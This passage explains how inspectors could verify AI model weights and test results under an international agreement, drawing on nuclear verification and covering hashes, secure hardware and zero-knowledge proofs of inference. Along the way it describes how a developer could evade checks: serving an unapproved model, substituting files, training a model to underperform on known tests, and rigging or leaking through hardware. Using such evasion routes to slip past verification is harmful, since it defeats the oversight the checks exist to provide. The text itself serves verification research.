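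An information barrier is a sealed box containing a detector and a small computer. The computer compares the detector's measurement with limits that both sides have agreed on, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, and turns on a green or a red light. The inspectors see only the light, so the details of the measurement stay hidden. The host may fear that the box is secretly storing the measurements, and the inspectors may fear that the host has rigged it to show green for a dummy.

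Another method avoids recording the secret at all. The host begins with a warhead that the inspectors accept as genuine, perhaps because they chose it at random from a deployed missile. It knows how many neutrons pass through each part of this warhead in a certain time. Before the test, it secretly loads each detector with the number needed to bring the total to an agreed figure. If 700 neutrons would pass through one spot and the agreed figure is 1,000, the host loads 300:

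300 + 700 = 1,000

If 400 would pass through another spot, the host loads 600. A genuine warhead gives a reading of about 1,000 everywhere, so the inspectors see a uniform image that reveals nothing about the design. If a dummy lets 850 neutrons through the first spot, the total there is 1,150. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is typically about 32, the square root of 1,000, so a difference of 150 would stand out.

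To stop the host from loading false numbers to suit a dummy, the inspectors choose at random which loaded detectors to use on the accepted warhead and which on the new one. If the host prepared one false set for a dummy, there would be a 50 per cent chance in each round that the inspectors used that set on the dummy. The host's chance of going undetected over five rounds would be about 3 per cent.

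Sébastien Philippe, Robert Goldston and colleagues tested the detectors for this method and published the results in *Nature Communications* in 2016. They used arrangements of small steel and aluminium cubes instead of warheads. Their detectors contained droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they needed no electronics that either side could tamper with. The experiment confirmed that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. The method would still depend on the inspectors having a genuine warhead to start from.

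### A hash of the weights

Comparing two files is easier than comparing two warheads, because digital copies match exactly. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, usually 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

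On their first visit, inspectors could watch an employee compute a hash of the weights and write it down. On the next visit, the employee would compute it again, and a match would show that the file had not changed. At 2 gigabytes a second, hashing the eight-bit version of Mistral Large 4 would take about nine minutes. The inspectors would leave with the 32-byte hash, which is about one 33-billionth the size of the file.

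For large files, a computer can instead build a Merkle tree. It cuts the file into pieces, hashes each one, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. If Mistral's file were split into about a million pieces of 1 megabyte each, checking one piece against the root would take about 20 other hashes, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Inspectors could spot-check the weights in a server's memory without reading the whole terabyte, but a machine would have to do the comparison to keep inspectors from seeing the pieces.

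Hashes have three main weaknesses. Inspectors can't tell from a match what the model can do. A company could also show them one file and serve its customers from another. And a harmless change, such as storing the weights in four bits instead of eight, produces a completely different hash, so a company that updated its model every week would need to register a new hash each time.

A published hash could help thieves, because anyone who downloaded leaked weights could use it to check that they were genuine. To avoid this, a company can mix secret random numbers into the calculation, producing a hiding commitment. Like a hash, the commitment prevents the company from substituting a different file later, but nobody can check a guess against it without those numbers.

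### Tests inside secure hardware

Some recent chips have a security feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run a calculation on data without showing it to each other. Inspections could use this feature.

The company and the inspectors agree on a test program, and both read its code. The company then supplies its weights and the inspectors supply their questions, both encrypted. Only the agreed program, running on a particular piece of hardware, can decrypt them. The program puts the questions to the model, scores the answers and releases the scores. The hardware digitally signs the scores to show that they came from this program and not from something the company wrote to produce good results.

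This procedure also hides the questions from the company, so it would be harder to train a model to do badly on them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the program could forbid the inspectors' tests from reading individual weights and limit the result to "pass" or "fail". Suppose a visit consists of 100 tests with one bit of output each. To carry off the eight-bit version of Mistral Large 4 through the results, inspectors would need

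(1.05 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 100 bits per visit = 84 billion visits

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a similar system for safety benchmarks, which would put the signed results in a public registry. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has already piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

Secure hardware should add little work to a test, because the chips do the normal calculation only once and the main addition is encryption. Model size matters mainly because every chip that holds part of the model has to be secure. The four-bit version of Mistral Large 4 would need four to eight secure B200s.

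The signature could also include a hash of the weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the weights and code in the test are the same as those the company deploys or trains, which would stop a company from showing inspectors the wrong file. The company's ordinary servers would then need secure hardware too, or the company would need some other way to prove which file they run.

The main weakness is the hardware. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security technology of this kind. Software updates can fix some of these faults, but faults in the chip itself are usually permanent. Scher and Thiergart warn that today's AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, and a treaty would have to assume such an opponent.

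### Proofs of a correct calculation

Inspectors can also use mathematics to check a model's answer without trusting the machine that produced it. Checking a calculation often takes much less work than doing it.

Most of the work in a language model is multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a company claims that

[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50]

where a semicolon starts a new row. Inspectors could repeat the multiplication, but there is a shorter way. They pick a random column of numbers, say [1; 2], and multiply the second matrix by it, which gives [17; 23]. They multiply the first matrix by that and get [63; 143]. Then they multiply the company's answer by [1; 2] and again get [63; 143], so the answer passes. If the company had written 23 instead of 22, the last step would have given [65; 143]. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes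 a billion small multiplications and the check only 3 million.

In this simple version, the inspectors have to see the matrices, one of which would contain the weights. Newer systems let inspectors check the calculation against a commitment to the weights instead. In a zero-knowledge proof, random numbers also mask the evidence, so inspectors learn nothing about the weights except that the calculation was correct.

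Until recently, cryptographic proofs that a model produced a given answer took far too long. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper proposes an alternative that takes milliseconds, in which the company commits to every step of the calculation and then reveals a few randomly chosen paths through it. This method is less certain to catch a false answer, and each proof reveals some of the weights. A proof is 3.4 megabytes, and roughly half of that is weights. Inspectors could therefore collect all of a 14-gigabyte model from about 8,000 proofs, if no two proofs revealed the same weights.

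Anthropic published a zero-knowledge system called FlashProve on 2 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). It handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip with Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. That is more than 5,000 times as fast as an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

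The same month, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, described a system for models of about 30 billion parameters that covers longer texts. The table compares the four.

| System | Parameters | Time to make a proof | Size of proof | Time to check it | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | 0.2 MB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| Random paths | 7 billion | Milliseconds | 3.4 MB | 0.01 seconds | No |
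| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 19 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |

Every Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg calculates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs and recommends Sable for open models. Two inspections with 10,000 questions each would reach that number.

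One H100 could produce FlashProve proofs for the 10,000 questions in about 26 hours if each question, with its answer, fitted into 1,024 tokens. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof normally covers only the next token after a text, which would suit multiple-choice questions. An optional setting checks a whole reply, but less strictly.

The proofs would take up about 188 gigabytes, nearly as much as the one-bit version of Mistral Large 4. The 100-megabyte allowance suggested earlier for everything inspectors take away would hold five proofs. Because the proofs look like random data, nobody could tell by looking at them whether they contained something else. It would be safer for inspectors to check them at the site and leave them there.

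FlashProve also needs a commitment to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes to prepare and can then be used for about 16 million requests (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). Making a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model. A company could hardly do this for every reply, but it could prove a sample. Proving one reply in every 1,000 would increase its chip time by about 7 to 9 per cent.

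The company would have to commit to all its replies before inspectors chose which ones to check, or it could use the approved model only for those. Suppose it secretly used a different model for 1 per cent of its replies. After 300 random checks, the chance of catching it at least once would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

This would work only if the company served its customers the exact version of the model that the proof covers. Chips normally calculate with decimal numbers and round them slightly differently depending on how busy they are. FlashProve and Sable avoid this by using whole numbers, which slightly changes the model. Solberg reports that Sable's version of one model picked the same next token as the original at 86 per cent of positions. Sable's versions of two other models scored within about 2 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic,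 so they would probably be close enough for measuring a dangerous ability. But a long reply from the original model would usually fail a check based on a proof for the whole-number version.

Zero-knowledge proofs can still leak information about a model. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, and according to Infobae, Anthropic warned that the time it takes to make a proof could leak information about the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, lists what its proofs would make public, including the dates when the company updates its model and an upper limit on the model's size. A rival could use these dates to follow the pace of development.

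The software may also contain mistakes. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's team wrote a computer-checked mathematical proof that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but the proof does not guarantee that the fast program people would use matches the protocol exactly.

Proofs about training are much further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tests models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, so a model the size of Mistral Large 4 would need 36 to 41 hours if the trend continued. For 512 tokens, proving the operations that the system covers took up to 131 seconds. At that speed, a training run on a trillion tokens would take about 8,000 years to prove in full, so inspectors could check only a tiny random sample of it.

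### Who would trust the equipment?

A host would worry that the inspectors' machine was copying its weights, while inspectors would worry that the host's machine reported a pass whatever the model did. Nuclear specialists have suggested building several identical devices, so that inspectors can pick some at random to take apart and use the others. If the host had tampered with one of ten devices, inspectors who dismantled nine and used the other would have a 90 per cent chance of finding the one it had tampered with.

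This works best for simple devices. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and a small change to the design would be very hard to find. The host would also want to keep or destroy any machine that had held its weights, so inspectors would have to do all their checking before the test.

Each side may also distrust chips made by the other. The United States would hardly trust a test that ran on a Huawei chip, and China might have similar doubts about NVIDIA. Baker and colleagues think the two sides might overcome this if the makers disclosed their designs and both sides checked finished chips against them. If the chips in use turned out to be insecure, though, countries might have to replace millions of them, so the researchers also consider separate devices, which specialists from both sides could design for security alone, and small groups of chips that both sides guard.

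A small group of chips would be enough to test a finished model, since eight can run Mistral Large 4. Vetting eight chips thoroughly would be far cheaper than replacing every chip in a data centre. The weights would have to be copied onto the vetted chips, so the room holding them should be inside the company's own building, behind the same limit on outgoing data. Scher and Thiergart also discuss whole data centres that both sides trust, which inspectors could use to repeat part of a training run, but they call this "a tall order".

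Zero-knowledge proofs require much less trust in hardware. The company makes the proof on its own machines, and the inspectors check it on theirs. A rigged chip at the company could not produce a valid proof of a false answer unless someone had found a flaw in the mathematics or the checking software. The company would still have to trust that the program making the proofs did not leak the weights, but it could examine the code itself. For models within its limits, FlashProve may therefore be more acceptable to rival governments than secure hardware, even though it costs far more to run.

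Daley wants any such system to let the inspected side check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He also wants specialists to measure how much information leaks when inspectors ask many questions or combine the answers with other sources, such as satellite pictures and job advertisements. Each test result might be harmless on its own, but several years of them could show a rival how fast a company was improving.

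Governments would also have to decide how much doubt they could accept. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. No instrument could have determined the right number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

Scientists from several countries later spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and their methods became part of the monitoring system for a comprehensive test ban. Daley suggests starting similar but much shorter rounds of joint tests for AI before governments fix their negotiating positions. For example, American and Chinese specialists could both try to extract an open model's weights from the same secure server. Neither side would risk a secret, because anyone can already download those weights.
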